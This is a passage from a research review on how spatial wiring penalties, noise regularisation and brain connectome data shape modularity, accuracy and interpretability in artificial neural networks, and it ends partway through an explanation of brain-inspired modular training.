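Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, used the design and task of the original seRNN study. They spaced 100 units evenly in a 5 × 5 × 4 box, where the longest possible connection was 6.4 times as long as the shortest. Every unit received input and contributed to the output, so the input and output connections gave no region of the box a special role.

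In the task, the network saw a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10, then two possible moves for another 20. It had to remember the goal and choose the move that ended closer to it. Chance accuracy was 25%, and the team reported results for networks above 90%.

They compared four penalties and trained 1,000 networks with each, gradually increasing λ from one network to the next:

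| Network group | Penalty |
|---|---|
| L1 baseline | ‖W‖ |
| Space only | ‖W ⊙ D‖ |
| Communicability only | ‖W ⊙ C‖ |
| seRNN | ‖W ⊙ D ⊙ C‖ |

The original study had already found that seRNNs became more modular than L1 networks on this task. Sheeran and colleagues found the same in spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses as neurons do. They trained 100 networks per group to recognise spoken digits in English and German. Because the result held across two very different kinds of network and task, the extra modularity probably comes from the penalty. But Q also rose during training in the L1 networks, so some of a seRNN's modularity might appear without any spatial term.

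The seRNNs and L1 networks differed most clearly in how their strong weights were distributed. Sheeran and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which is high when a unit's connections have similar strengths and low when a few dominate. A unit with four equal connections has an entropy of 2 bits, and a unit with all its strength in one connection has an entropy of 0. Among seRNNs, the more modular networks had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. They conclude that L1 can produce many different modular arrangements, while the seRNN penalty restricts training to a much smaller set.

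Distance appears to cause most of this restriction, since the networks with the space-only penalty had the lowest entropy of the four groups. In an example seRNN, longer connections tended to be weaker, with a correlation of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. L1 networks had no such relationship. At a correlation of −0.28, a linear relationship with distance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the weights, so position is far from a complete guide to the wiring even in a seRNN.

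The eigenvalues of a network's weight matrix describe how patterns of activity grow, shrink or rotate from step to step, and real eigenvalues exclude smooth rotation. As λ increased, the eigenvalues of the seRNNs moved towards the real line and spread out along it, which suggests a wider range of timescales. Those of the L1 networks changed much less. Distance may also explain the change in the seRNNs, because the distance between two units is the same in both directions. The penalty therefore tends to make the weights of the two connections between them more alike, and a matrix in which the two weights are equal for every pair of units has only real eigenvalues.

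It is harder to attribute a particular property to the communicability term. Communicability was concentrated in fewer pairs of units in seRNNs than in L1 networks, but the seRNN penalty also includes distance. Results from Shakiba and colleagues suggest that the term may affect small-world structure. They used the small-world coefficient, which compares a network's clustering and path lengths with those of a random network and is above 1 when clustering is high relative to path length. Networks whose penalty combined distance and communicability as the seRNN's does scored about 1.5 to 2.5, including those on an artificial grid. Networks with an alternative version of the communicability term stayed near 1, as did the more weakly constrained networks. The effect of communicability on accuracy was smaller and varied by task.

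Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, tested the full seRNN penalty on a different task, in which a network had to remember the season and decide whether a food was safe to eat. They trained 20 networks at each combination of size and penalty strength (λ). As λ rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the median connection became shorter, but a few long connections usually remained. All networks had a small-world coefficient above 1, and the coefficient generally increased with λ. Values of λ between 0.05 and 0.10 gave the best compromise between structure and accuracy.

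The effect on modularity was less consistent. In networks of 100 and 200 units, Q increased with λ but reached only about 0.15 to 0.18. In networks of 50 units, Q was about 0.26 under the weakest penalties, then fell and rose again as λ increased. Network size therefore affected Q at least as much as the penalty did. The study also had no L1 baseline, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of losing connections.

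### Wiring cost with a fixed number of connections

A distance penalty removes connections as well as shortening them. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) kept the number of connections constant. Their recurrent networks had 131 units at random positions on a circle and less than 10% of the possible connections (1,500 in one example).

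Training alternated between adjusting the weights and rewiring the network. Each round of rewiring deleted some connections and added the same number elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues added the wiring cost to the loss, multiplied by a constant η that corresponds to λ. They also changed the rewiring so that longer connections were less likely to be added. The baseline networks had the same number of connections but no wiring cost.

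The team varied η from 0.00001 to 0.01 in networks that identified human activities such as walking and sitting from sensor data. As η increased, accuracy sometimes rose slightly, then stayed level over a range and finally fell. Modularity and clustering (the tendency of a unit's neighbours to connect to each other) rose considerably, peaked near the range where accuracy was best, and then declined. The same pattern appeared with three different rewiring algorithms. A distance penalty is therefore most useful at moderate strength.

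Penalizing connection length also improved accuracy across four types of recurrent network and three datasets, and could give higher accuracy than an L1 penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it makes good weights easier to find. Without positions, many networks are equivalent because swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. A distance penalty is lower for some of these equivalent networks than for others.

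Because the number of connections was fixed, the result is good evidence that short wiring raises Q without any change in sparsity. It does not show that the penalty alone is responsible, because the rewiring also favoured short connections. It also does not rule out the explanation from the circle example, in which local wiring scores highly without any borders.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for functional modules as well. They divided each trained network into groups with an algorithm that searches for the highest Q, then removed one group at a time and measured the accuracy for each of seven activities. One example network with a wiring cost had four distinct modules, and removing a module harmed some activities much more than others. The team calculated two scores:

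- Task variance measures how unevenly the removal of one module affects the different activities.
- Module variance measures how much the damage to one activity depends on which module is removed.

Both scores were significantly higher with a wiring cost under all three rewiring algorithms, in ten runs of each. But the networks without a wiring cost split into more groups, so their groups were smaller on average. Removing a smaller group usually does less damage to every activity, which alone would lower both scores. A comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from the modules themselves.

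### Modules without a distance penalty

Mészáros and colleagues compared a distance penalty with L1 more directly. They trained spiking networks with 128 hidden units to recognise spoken digits, using 20 random starting points for each setting. In the first group, the units had no positions, and the networks learned the delay of each connection separately. In the second, the units had positions that set the delays. Both groups had an L1 penalty. The third group was like the second, but with a distance penalty instead of L1. The team divided every distance by the average distance so that the overall pressure on the weights stayed similar when the network changed shape.

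Modularity rose in all three groups as the penalty became stronger. It peaked under L1 but kept rising up to the strongest setting under the distance penalty. Unlike modularity, clustering was higher under L1 than under the distance penalty. A network can thus have many closed triangles of connections without dividing into clear modules, so a study that measures only one of the two properties may be misleading.

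At the strongest settings, the networks trained with L1 had stopped using their recurrent connections, and removing all of them did not reduce accuracy. The Q of those connections therefore has no bearing on how these networks perform the task. The comparison is more informative at moderate settings, where L1 also increased modularity.

A task with obvious parts does not guarantee modular wiring under an L1 penalty either. Sharma and colleagues gave recurrent networks 16 noisy inputs in four groups and trained them to report the average of each group. The networks had 16 hidden units, enough to handle each group separately, but their recurrent weights had no visible blocks and correlated only 0.24 with the pattern of the ideal solution. When the researchers added up all the routes from each input to each output, the four groups appeared clearly and the correlation was 0.99.

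The 0.24 is weak evidence that the modules were absent, because hidden units have no natural order, and even a perfectly modular network's weight table would look patternless until someone sorted the units. The result does show that the four groups can be separate in what the network computes without being visible in the raw weights.

Sharma and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the strength of all routes from input to output, again without giving the units positions. These networks had larger weights than the L1 networks but weaker routes overall, and the best of them made smaller errors. Like the communicability term in a seRNN, this penalty acts on indirect routes, which L1 does not take into account.

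### Modules from noise

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) obtained modules without using positions or distances. Their networks had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different function of just one input, so four separate networks could have solved the task. Ordinary training usually produces instead a network that mixes the inputs in its early layers and separates them again later.

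The team then added random noise to the activity of every unit during training. The networks remained mixed when the noise had the same size for all units, but separated into four modules when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons.

Noise of this kind adds error when a network mixes inputs. Suppose that the first output should not depend on the second input, but two units carry information about that input to it, each with an activity of 5, through weights of +1 and −1. Without noise, their contributions cancel exactly. If each unit's noise is typically 10% of its activity, or 0.5, the output has a typical error of about 0.7. A network that never sends the second input to that output avoids this error. If the noise were instead the same size at every level of activity, silencing the two units would not reduce the error, because silent units would be as noisy as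 active ones.

Qian and colleagues worked out how much error the noise adds on average, and turned the result into a penalty that needs no noise:

λ Σ wᵢⱼ² hⱼ²

Here hⱼ is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The penalty on a connection is large when the connection is strong and its sending unit is very active. Training with this penalty produced the same four modules. For noise of constant size, the calculation gives the common L2 penalty, λ Σ wᵢⱼ², which does not depend on activity. L2 does not discourage mixing, because two separate channels with weights of 1 have the same sum of squares, 2, as two fully mixed channels with four weights of about 0.71.

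In the experiments, L2 produced dense networks without modules. In a network with one hidden layer, L1 produced sparse connections but no modules. In deeper networks, L1 made the weights so sparse that the team's measure of modularity became unstable, so it is unclear whether those networks were modular. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, also produced modules, because the disturbance it causes is larger for more active units.

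Modularity also depends on the units' activation function. The modules did not appear in linear networks, and they were weaker when the units' response levelled off at high input.

The modules also followed the structure of the task. In one version, the network had to combine two of the four inputs before applying the functions. Its first layer had three modules, one of which contained both of those inputs, and the later layers had four. In another version, the network had to combine two of the results at the end, and only the last layer mixed them. If the researchers had built in four modules by hand, they would have had to know in advance which layer should do the mixing.

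But finding the modules takes a great deal of data. To learn that an output does not depend on a particular input, the network needs examples that are close together in all inputs, so that it can compare the effects of small changes. Suppose two examples count as close in an input only if they fall in the same tenth of its range. Two inputs then give 100 combinations of tenths and eight give 100 million, and each combination needs several examples. Qian and colleagues derived this exponential growth in the data needed and also found it in their experiments. A network that already had the right modules could in principle learn from about as many examples as a single input requires. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution may have found the right modules for brains, which develop much of their modular structure early in life.

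### Space, sparsity and the task

The noise experiments show that neither distance nor sparsity is necessary for modules, at least in a small network whose task separates cleanly. In the seRNN experiments, the distance penalty raised modularity on two tasks that do not obviously divide into independent jobs, choosing between two moves and recognising a spoken digit, so a high Q does not require a separable task.

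Sparsity has a smaller and less reliable effect on modularity. Sheeran and colleagues and Mészáros and colleagues both found that L1 regularization increased Q in their networks, but Qian and colleagues found no modules when they used it in a one-layer test. Zhang and colleagues raised Q without changing the number of connections, so sparsity alone cannot explain the spatial effect.

For modules to have a location, the network's units must be laid out in space. Units in an ordinary layer can be swapped without changing the network's output, so L1 gives training no reason to put similar units side by side. *Growing Brains* (2023) found that units with similar functions were neighbours in networks trained with BIMT, but in networks trained with L1 or no penalty, their placement did not differ significantly from chance.

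We still cannot tell what a module does from its location. Mészáros and colleagues found that units receiving similar sound frequencies lay close together in their networks, and they could accurately predict a unit's position from its input weights. But they could not say exactly what each cluster of neighbouring units did. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task and propose repeating the experiment with tasks made of distinct parts.

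## Does it matter that the geometry or wiring comes from a real brain?

Most of the spatial networks described so far had invented layouts, such as an evenly spaced box or a circle, and a distance penalty could make them more modular. Modularity therefore does not require brain data. Real data might still produce networks that learn better, or that resemble brains in ways an invented layout does not. To test this, researchers compare the real data with a scrambled version that keeps some of its overall properties. For geometry, this can be a layout with similar distances but with the units in the wrong places. For wiring, it is usually a connectome after degree-preserving rewiring, which changes which neurons are connected but keeps the number of connections each one has.

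### Human brain geometry

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave the units of recurrent networks positions from the human cortex. Each of the 100 units stood for one left-hemisphere parcel of the Schaefer atlas, and the distance between two units was the straight-line distance between the centres of their parcels. The networks learned a working-memory task in which they received a target stimulus, then three test stimuli separated by delays, and had to respond only to the test stimulus that matched the target. Chance accuracy was 33%.

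The team trained 100 networks in each of three classes. In unconstrained networks, every unit received input and produced output. In restricted networks, only the 14 units that stood for visual regions received input, and only the 27 units that stood for the default mode network produced output. The third class combined this restriction with a penalty based on brain geometry.

| Network class | Average accuracy | Training epochs until accuracy levelled off | Match to human brain activity (z-score) |
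|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 92% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Restricted input and output | 74% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| Restricted, with brain geometry | 76% | 11,729 | 5.54 |

Restricting the input and output lowered performance by 18 percentage points. Adding geometry recovered less than two of those points, which is small compared with the variation among networks of the same class (standard deviations of 6 and 10 points). Geometry had a clearer effect on learning speed. Networks with geometry needed little more than half as many epochs as those with only the restrictions, but the unconstrained networks still learned almost three times as fast as those with geometry.

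The geometric term is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the weights and the closeness of the units they connect, rather than a distance penalty. Suppose three connections span distances of 1, 2 and 3 and have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The correlation with closeness is perfect, and the wiring cost (the sum of each weight times its distance) is 10. If every weight becomes ten times larger, the correlation is still perfect but the wiring cost is 100. A separate L2 term discourages large weights, but it treats long and short connections alike. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a brain-like spatial pattern, and only indirectly the effect of saving wire.

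To compare the networks with people, Beyh and colleagues extracted the five main patterns of activity from each trained network and calculated how much of 100 people's fMRI activity those patterns could account for. The people had performed a different working-memory task, and the networks were not trained on the scans. Since any five patterns account for some of the activity, the team used 1,000 random sets of five as a baseline. The z-scores in the table are the number of standard deviations above that baseline.

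To test whether the real geometry mattered, the team created 200 permuted layouts by rotating the parcels on a spherical model of the cortex and assigning each one to the location of another parcel. They then trained five new networks on every layout. These networks had an average z-score of 3.42, and none of the 200 layouts matched the real one. Much of the resemblance to brain activity therefore comes from a smooth spatial layout, but the true arrangement of the regions adds to it.

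Rotation keeps neighbouring parcels near each other, so many pairs of regions that are close in the brain probably stayed close in the permuted layouts. This makes the real layout's advantage more impressive, but the control does not test how well a layout unrelated to the cortex, such as a box, would have done.

The real layout also did significantly better than the permuted layouts on a second measure of brain resemblance. Neuroscientists can arrange cortical regions along an axis from those that handle sensation and movement to those that combine many kinds of information. Activity patterns from the networks with geometry accounted for 49% of the variation along this axis, compared with 4% for each of the other classes and 68% for patterns taken directly from fMRI. But Beyh and colleagues report the permuted control only for these two measures, so any smooth layout might have sped up learning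 just as much.

Geometry did not produce brain-like activity without training on the task. Early in training, the weights came to resemble the brain's layout closely, but the match between the networks' activity and fMRI stayed near chance. That match then improved, and later the weights moved partly away from the layout as accuracy rose. At the same moderate similarity to the layout, the fMRI match had a z-score of about 1.5 early in training and 6.3 later. During the last phase, the networks also developed hubs, more clustering and some long connections.

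### Positions and activity from mouse cortex

Shakiba and colleagues tested positions and initial weights separately, using data on individual neurons from a mouse's visual cortex. Their main experiment compared 11 kinds of 312-unit network, training each kind 20 times on each of three tasks. The four kinds below all had the seRNN penalty on distance and communicability. Chance accuracy was 25% on the first task, which involved choosing a movement, and 50% on the other two.

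| Initial weights | Layout | Choosing a movement | Judging a noisy stimulus | Responding or withholding a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Artificial grid | 62% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Mouse neurons | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| From recorded activity | Mouse neurons | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| From recorded activity, then permuted | Mouse neurons | 95% | 87% | 95% |

With standard initial weights, networks using the mouse coordinates succeeded on two tasks where those using a regular grid performed at chance. But in those networks, only its position linked a unit to a particular neuron. The units were otherwise interchangeable before training, so only the overall shape of the layout could matter, such as its mix of short and long distances. A random cloud of points with the same mix might work equally well, and the comparison with a regular grid doesn't rule that out. The penalty's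 strength, λ, was also the same for both layouts, so if their average distances differed, the overall pressure on the weights did too.

The advantage of real coordinates was much smaller when the initial weights came from recorded activity. In networks with another form of the communicability term, replacing the grid with mouse coordinates raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on each task, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Even larger differences may partly reflect chance. The second kind of network in the table scored 81% and 94% on the last two tasks in the main experiment, but 95% and 83% in a separate set of runs alongside a test of the initial weights. That test should not have affected these scores, because this kind of network used standard initial weights.

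Initial weights from recorded activity gave the largest improvement, but permuting them made no significant difference. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the weights' overall statistics matter more than which neuron has which weights. Another test complicates this conclusion. When they replaced the initial weights with random draws from the same distribution of values, accuracy in the network with mouse coordinates and the seRNN penalty fell to 65% on the first task and to chance on the others.

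These results are hard to reconcile if the permutation moved every weight independently. A 312-unit network has about 97,000 recurrent weights, and shuffling that many should have nearly the same effect as drawing new ones from their distribution. The permutation may instead have reassigned whole neurons to new positions, which would preserve groups of neurons with related activity, whereas redrawing the weights would destroy them. In that case, the pattern among the weights would matter, but not how they matched the positions.

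The most modular networks had a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, while many of the others had about 0.1. Three kinds of network reached this range, all with mouse coordinates and the seRNN penalty. One of them had standard initial weights and another had permuted ones, so the modules did not depend on weights from recorded activity. High accuracy did not depend on strong modularity either, because a less modular kind of network reached 98.5% on the first task. Its penalty pushed its distribution of communicability towards that of the measured wiring.

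The team calculated Q from only the strongest 10% of connections and treated them as equally strong, so their values are not directly comparable with Q calculated from all of a network's weights.

### How to shuffle a connectome

Degree-preserving rewiring repeatedly picks two connections at random, say from neuron A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with connections from A to D and from C to B. Each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs. The procedure rejects any swap that would duplicate a connection or connect a neuron to itself.

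A shuffled connectome is an important control because it keeps the original's hubs, which are neurons with many more connections than others. A completely random network has no hubs, so if a connectome outperforms it, the hubs may be the reason. Any difference between a connectome and its shuffled version must come from something else.

Swapping connections breaks up communities of neurons, removes most reciprocal connections (where two neurons each connect to the other) and changes the number of steps between inputs and outputs. It also ignores physical distance, so a swap can replace two short connections with two long ones.

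The number of swaps also matters. Each swap moves two connections, so after s random swaps per connection, about e^(−2s) of the connections have never moved. That is 14% at one swap per connection and less than 0.01% at five.

### Fly wiring that outperforms its shuffled versions

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system as a connectivity mask, meaning that they used the synapse data only to decide which connections existed. Their network had 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections, each with its own trainable weight and a random starting value. They trained separate networks on addition and a small language task, neither of which flies perform.

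The addition problems used whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The team trained the network on 3,584 problems and tested it on 792 others, keeping reversed pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set. Average accuracy was 92.77% with the fly's wiring and 67.93% with shuffled wiring. The four runs with the fly's wiring ranged from 79% to 99%, all above the 72% reached by the best of the eight runs with shuffled wiring.

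In the language task, the network received signals at sensory neurons in the fly's legs and learned to describe them with a vocabulary of 100 words. In one test scene, strong pressure on the right middle leg was followed by weak movement on the right front leg. Each scene had a partner in which the same events happened in the opposite order. The network passed only if it gave both correct pairings of scene and description a higher probability than both incorrect ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in six.

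The average score was 61.59% with the fly's wiring and 44.17% with shuffled wiring, across four choices of which neurons received the words and which produced the answer. The real wiring did better with each choice. For one choice, Cho and colleagues made 20 shuffled versions, which scored between 37% and 59%, while the real wiring scored 71%. That choice had the largest gap, and they had also used it to develop their settings. The gap averaged about 14 percentage points across the other three, which may be a better guide to the gap a new choice would produce.

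Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, applied fly wiring to a more natural task, using a controller called FlyGM to move the body of a simulated fly. The connections and their strengths come from the connectome of a female fly and stay fixed. Training adjusts a set of numbers that describe each neuron, functions that all neurons share, and the parts that handle input and output. The controller first learned to imitate an existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful movement.

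The main measure was angle error. Across four combinations of walking speed and turning rate, it ranged from 4.96 to 8.29 degrees for FlyGM and from 7.77 to 13.55 degrees for a controller with degree-preserving rewiring. The comparison is not quite fair, because FlyGM's connections had strengths and signs based on synapse counts and neurotransmitters, whereas the rewired controller's connections all had the same strength.

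Jin and colleagues also tested a version of FlyGM with equal connection strengths, which allows a better comparison. In the fastest-turning condition, its error was 11.00, compared with 8.29 for the full model and 13.55 for the shuffled one. About half of the gap between the full and shuffled models therefore came from the connection strengths. In slow, straight walking, equal strengths made almost no difference, and the real wiring kept its whole advantage (4.91 against 7.84).

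### An advantage that disappeared

Dhiman reached the opposite conclusion with the fly visual system model. The task was to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman first reproduced an apparent advantage for the fly's wiring, then removed its possible causes one at a time. In the table, a positive number means the fly's wiring had the lower loss after five training steps.

| Starting parameters | Comparison network | Loss of comparison network minus loss with fly wiring |
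|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the fly's wiring | Random | +0.184 |
| New | Random | −0.002 |
| New | Degree-preserving rewiring | +0.0003 |

In the initial comparison, the fly's network and the random network both started with parameters tuned to the fly's real wiring. Once both had new starting parameters, the difference in loss vanished. The fly's network still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage also disappeared when Dhiman switched to a degree-preserving control. Five shuffled networks, each with three sets of starting parameters, gave the same result.

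Both of Dhiman's corrections are sound, and Cho and colleagues' experiments already include them. Cho and colleagues started all their networks from random weights, and their shuffled versions kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The corrections therefore can't explain why the results differ.

The length of training is the most likely explanation for the difference. Dhiman compared the networks after only 5 and 10 training steps, while Cho and colleagues trained theirs for up to 100 passes through the addition problems. After five steps, Dhiman's average loss was 0.5155 with the fly's wiring and 0.5172 with shuffled wiring. If the software averages the squared error over the two numbers that encode direction, as is usual, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. In that case, neither network had learned anything useful yet, so the comparison could not have revealed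 an advantage that develops later.

Dhiman's shuffling also left most of the fly's wiring intact. It made 250,000 swaps in a network with about 1.5 million connections, or roughly 0.17 per connection. At least two thirds of the connections must have stayed in place, and the formula above gives about 72%. Dhiman mentions both limitations. But incomplete shuffling cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference in loss had already disappeared in the comparison with a completely random network.

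The models also differ in how many parameters training can change. Dhiman's model kept the 734 shared parameters of the fly visual system model, while Cho and colleagues adjusted every connection separately. The two studies also used different tasks. Dhiman's study is good evidence that reused parameters can create a false advantage for real wiring, but we can learn little from it about networks after full training.

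### What the shuffling removed

Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, after which only about 0.6% of the original connections were present. Almost none of these can have escaped swapping, so later swaps must have recreated most of them by chance. Their control is therefore far more thorough than Dhiman's. But the swapping also removes several properties of the fly's wiring at once, so we can't tell from the result which of them was useful.

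In the fly, 29.9% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, but only 0.5% did after shuffling. Each reciprocal pair forms a loop between two neurons, and loops let activity continue after an input ends. In the language task, the network has to retain the sensations while it processes the words, so losing these loops could reduce accuracy even if modules had no effect.

Shuffling also shortened the routes from sensory neurons to output neurons, from an average of 2.55 connections to 1.38. Cho and colleagues found that every output neuron was reachable in both the real and the shuffled networks, so disconnected outputs do not explain the lower scores. They propose controls that preserve reciprocal connections, communities or route lengths. A simple control for reciprocity would swap two-way connections only with other two-way connections. If the fly's advantage disappeared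 under that control, reciprocity would be enough to explain it.

Reciprocal connections may not matter equally in every circuit. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports tests of how well models of the fly's head-direction circuit remembered a heading. Moving 20% of the one-way connections raised the error from 1.7 degrees with the original wiring to 18.5 degrees, while moving 20% of the reciprocal ones gave an error of 1.5 degrees. However, moving the reciprocal connections disturbed the wiring less by the study's measure of wiring distance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

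For the same circuit, the conclusion also depends on the choice of control. The real wiring held a heading better than 29 of 30 random rewirings, but better than only 24 of 30 rewirings that preserved each neuron's number of connections. If the real wiring had no advantage over these degree-preserving rewirings, it would still do at least this well about 23% of the time, so the experiment did not establish an advantage over them.

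### Would another small-world network do as well?

Even if brain-derived wiring clearly outperforms shuffled wiring, that does not show that a brain was necessary. Shuffling makes a network less clustered and less small-world, so the advantage may come from those properties, and engineers can build small-world networks without brain data. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in reservoirs built from human connectomes, with readouts trained to imitate a complicated mathematical system.

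The usual way of shuffling a connectome that has connection strengths changes both which regions connect and which connection has which strength. Bertamini and colleagues first separated these effects by keeping the real wiring and shuffling only the strengths. In 200 adult connectomes, the original network performed 0.98 standard deviations better than fully shuffled versions, and the network with only its strengths shuffled performed 0.70 standard deviations better than those same versions. The placement of strengths therefore caused 28% of the apparent advantage. With two other methods of assigning strengths, it caused 56% and 75%.

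Scans of 524 newborns gave a larger wiring effect than the adult scans, at 2.28 standard deviations. The effect was present in babies born at 23 to 42 weeks of pregnancy, and the length of pregnancy explained less than 2% of the variation. The difference between adults and newborns may not reflect age, because the two datasets used different atlases and processing methods.

The team then built artificial networks with the same number of nodes and connections as the newborn brains, the same connection strengths, and closely matched total strength at each node. They started with a ring in which every node connects to its neighbours, then redirected some of the connections at random. This produces Watts–Strogatz networks, a standard example of small-world networks. These networks outperformed the newborn connectomes by one method of comparison and were statistically indistinguishable by another.

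Bertamini and colleagues varied how small-world their networks were by redirecting connections, which gradually makes such a network random. The wiring effect averaged 3.18 standard deviations in the strongly small-world networks and 0.08 in those that were barely small-world. A generic small-world pattern was therefore enough to produce the benefit on this task.

These reservoirs had at most 90 nodes, and their performance depended on the readout's settings. A slightly stronger penalty on the readout's weights considerably reduced the newborn advantage over degree-preserving rewiring. The result may not carry over to a trained network with 166,700 neurons. But neither Cho and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues compared the fly's wiring with a matched small-world network, so their results don't show whether an artificial network could do equally well. Dhiman attempted this comparison, but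 the calculations for the small-world and ring networks failed before it was complete.

Other reservoir studies also trace benefits of real wiring to simple properties. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (McAllister, Houghton and colleagues, 2026) compared fly-based reservoirs with random ones of the same sparsity on eight tasks. The fly-based reservoirs better tolerated losing neurons and having their settings changed. The fly's unusually numerous self-connections, through which a neuron's output returns to itself, were enough to explain the difference. *Connectomes inform function* (Morra, Fouke and colleagues, 2025) found that fly-based reservoirs were better at predicting chaotic signals, and that the network's clustering improved its predictions.

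A designer can add self-connections or clustering to any network, so connectomes may be most useful for finding out which properties to copy. Once researchers know that a property helps, they may no longer need the connectome.

### None of these studies tested interpretability

These experiments measured accuracy, learning speed, robustness, resemblance to brain activity or properties of the wiring. None of them tested whether real brain data helped explain how a network works. Shakiba and colleagues measured Q but did not disable any modules to find out what those modules did. Beyh and colleagues noticed apparent modules in their networks' activity but did not test what they did either.

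Jin and colleagues say that FlyGM improves interpretability, citing activity plots. When they grouped the neurons by biological class, such as sensory or motor, the classes responded differently as the simulated fly walked, paused and turned. A controller with a completely random network showed no comparable differences. However, the number of connections per neuron varies more in a fly than in a random network, and this alone might explain the differences between classes. The degree-preserving version could have tested this, but the team compared the plots only with those of the random network. They also didn't disable a class to see which movements suffered.

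Giving a unit a biological name does not explain it either. In the networks of Beyh and colleagues, 14 units are called "visual" because the researchers sent the stimuli to them. Readers cannot tell from the label what those units do with a stimulus, or whether other units do the same thing.

The head-direction models offer the best hint that real wiring could make a network easier to understand. In a pilot experiment, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* examined how trained networks stored a heading. With the fly's wiring, the activity for different headings formed a nearly round ring, so each heading corresponded to a position on it. Networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring could also hold a heading, but their activity formed a distorted loop whose distance from the centre varied about three times as much.

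A round ring is easier to describe than a distorted loop. But neuroscientists already knew that this circuit tracks heading, so they knew what to look for. The stored headings were also fragile. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error from below 2 degrees to between 10 and 28 degrees.

Higher accuracy does not show that a network is easier to interpret. A network that solves 93% of addition problems and one that solves 68% may have learned different methods, so any difference in how easy they are to explain could come from the methods rather than the wiring. A fair test would compare equally accurate networks with real wiring, shuffled wiring that keeps reciprocal connections and communities, and artificial small-world wiring. Researchers could then measure how many units they need to explain a behaviour, and whether disabling one module impairs only one task. For now, researchers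 who want modules for interpretability have no experimental reason to prefer measured brain coordinates to invented ones.

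## What is brain-inspired modular training, and what did it make visible?

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) trains a network so that a person can see its parts in a drawing of its connections. It penalizes longer connections more heavily and periodically swaps the units' positions, but it uses no brain data. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced the method in *Seeing is Believing*, and much of the support for the claim that such a penalty makes networks easier to interpret comes from their demonstrations.

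### Why ordinary units have no place

Liu, Gan and Tegmark conjecture that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because nothing in their training depends on where a unit is. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. The first has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has weights of −1 and 4. The output is:

3f(2x) + 4f(−x)

Swapping the units along with their weights reverses the order of the two terms but doesn't change the output or the L1 penalty, which is 10 either way.

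This property is permutation symmetry, and it holds for layers of any size. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general argument for a network with two weight tables, W₁ and W₂. If P is a table that reorders the hidden units, then:

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

The first step works because f acts on each unit separately, so it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it. In the second step, Pᵀ undoes the reordering. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) points out that the reordered network has different parameters but computes the same function. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and training doesn't favor any of them. A network with separate parts can therefore look tangled when drawn.

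A distance penalty removes the symmetry, because moving a unit changes the lengths of its connections. The symmetry explains why modules have no location, but a lack of modules would need another explanation, since Q does not depend on the order of the units, and Qian and colleagues obtained modules without giving units positions.

### Positions, penalty and swaps

BIMT spaces the units of each layer evenly along a line of width A and places the next layer a distance v above it. The length d of a connection is its horizontal offset plus v. Training then minimises:

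loss + λ(Σ d|w| + v Σ |b|)

The second sum covers the units' biases. A and v determine how strongly training favours short connections. In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and v was 0.1, so training penalised a connection across the whole width about 21 times as heavily as a vertical one of the same strength. For most of the larger tasks, v was 0.5 and the ratio was about 5.

The team also varied λ during training. For the formulas, it was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000, and 0.001 for the last 5,000. The weaker penalty at the end lets the remaining connections fit the data more closely.

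Every 200 steps, the method pauses training to swap units. It scores each unit's importance by summing the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights, then picks the highest-scoring units in each layer (six for the formulas, 30 for larger tasks). It tests swapping each of these with every other unit in the layer, and makes the swap that reduces the wiring cost most, if any does. For six units in a layer of 20, this takes at most 114 comparisons. Inputs and outputs can also be swapped, except for the pixels of an image.

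The swaps are necessary because gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, can leave long connections in place. Suppose a unit on the left relays a signal from an input on the right to an output on the right. Its two connections each have weight 1 and length 2, so with λ at 1 the penalty is 4. A unit on the right could relay the same signal through connections of length 1, for a penalty of 2.

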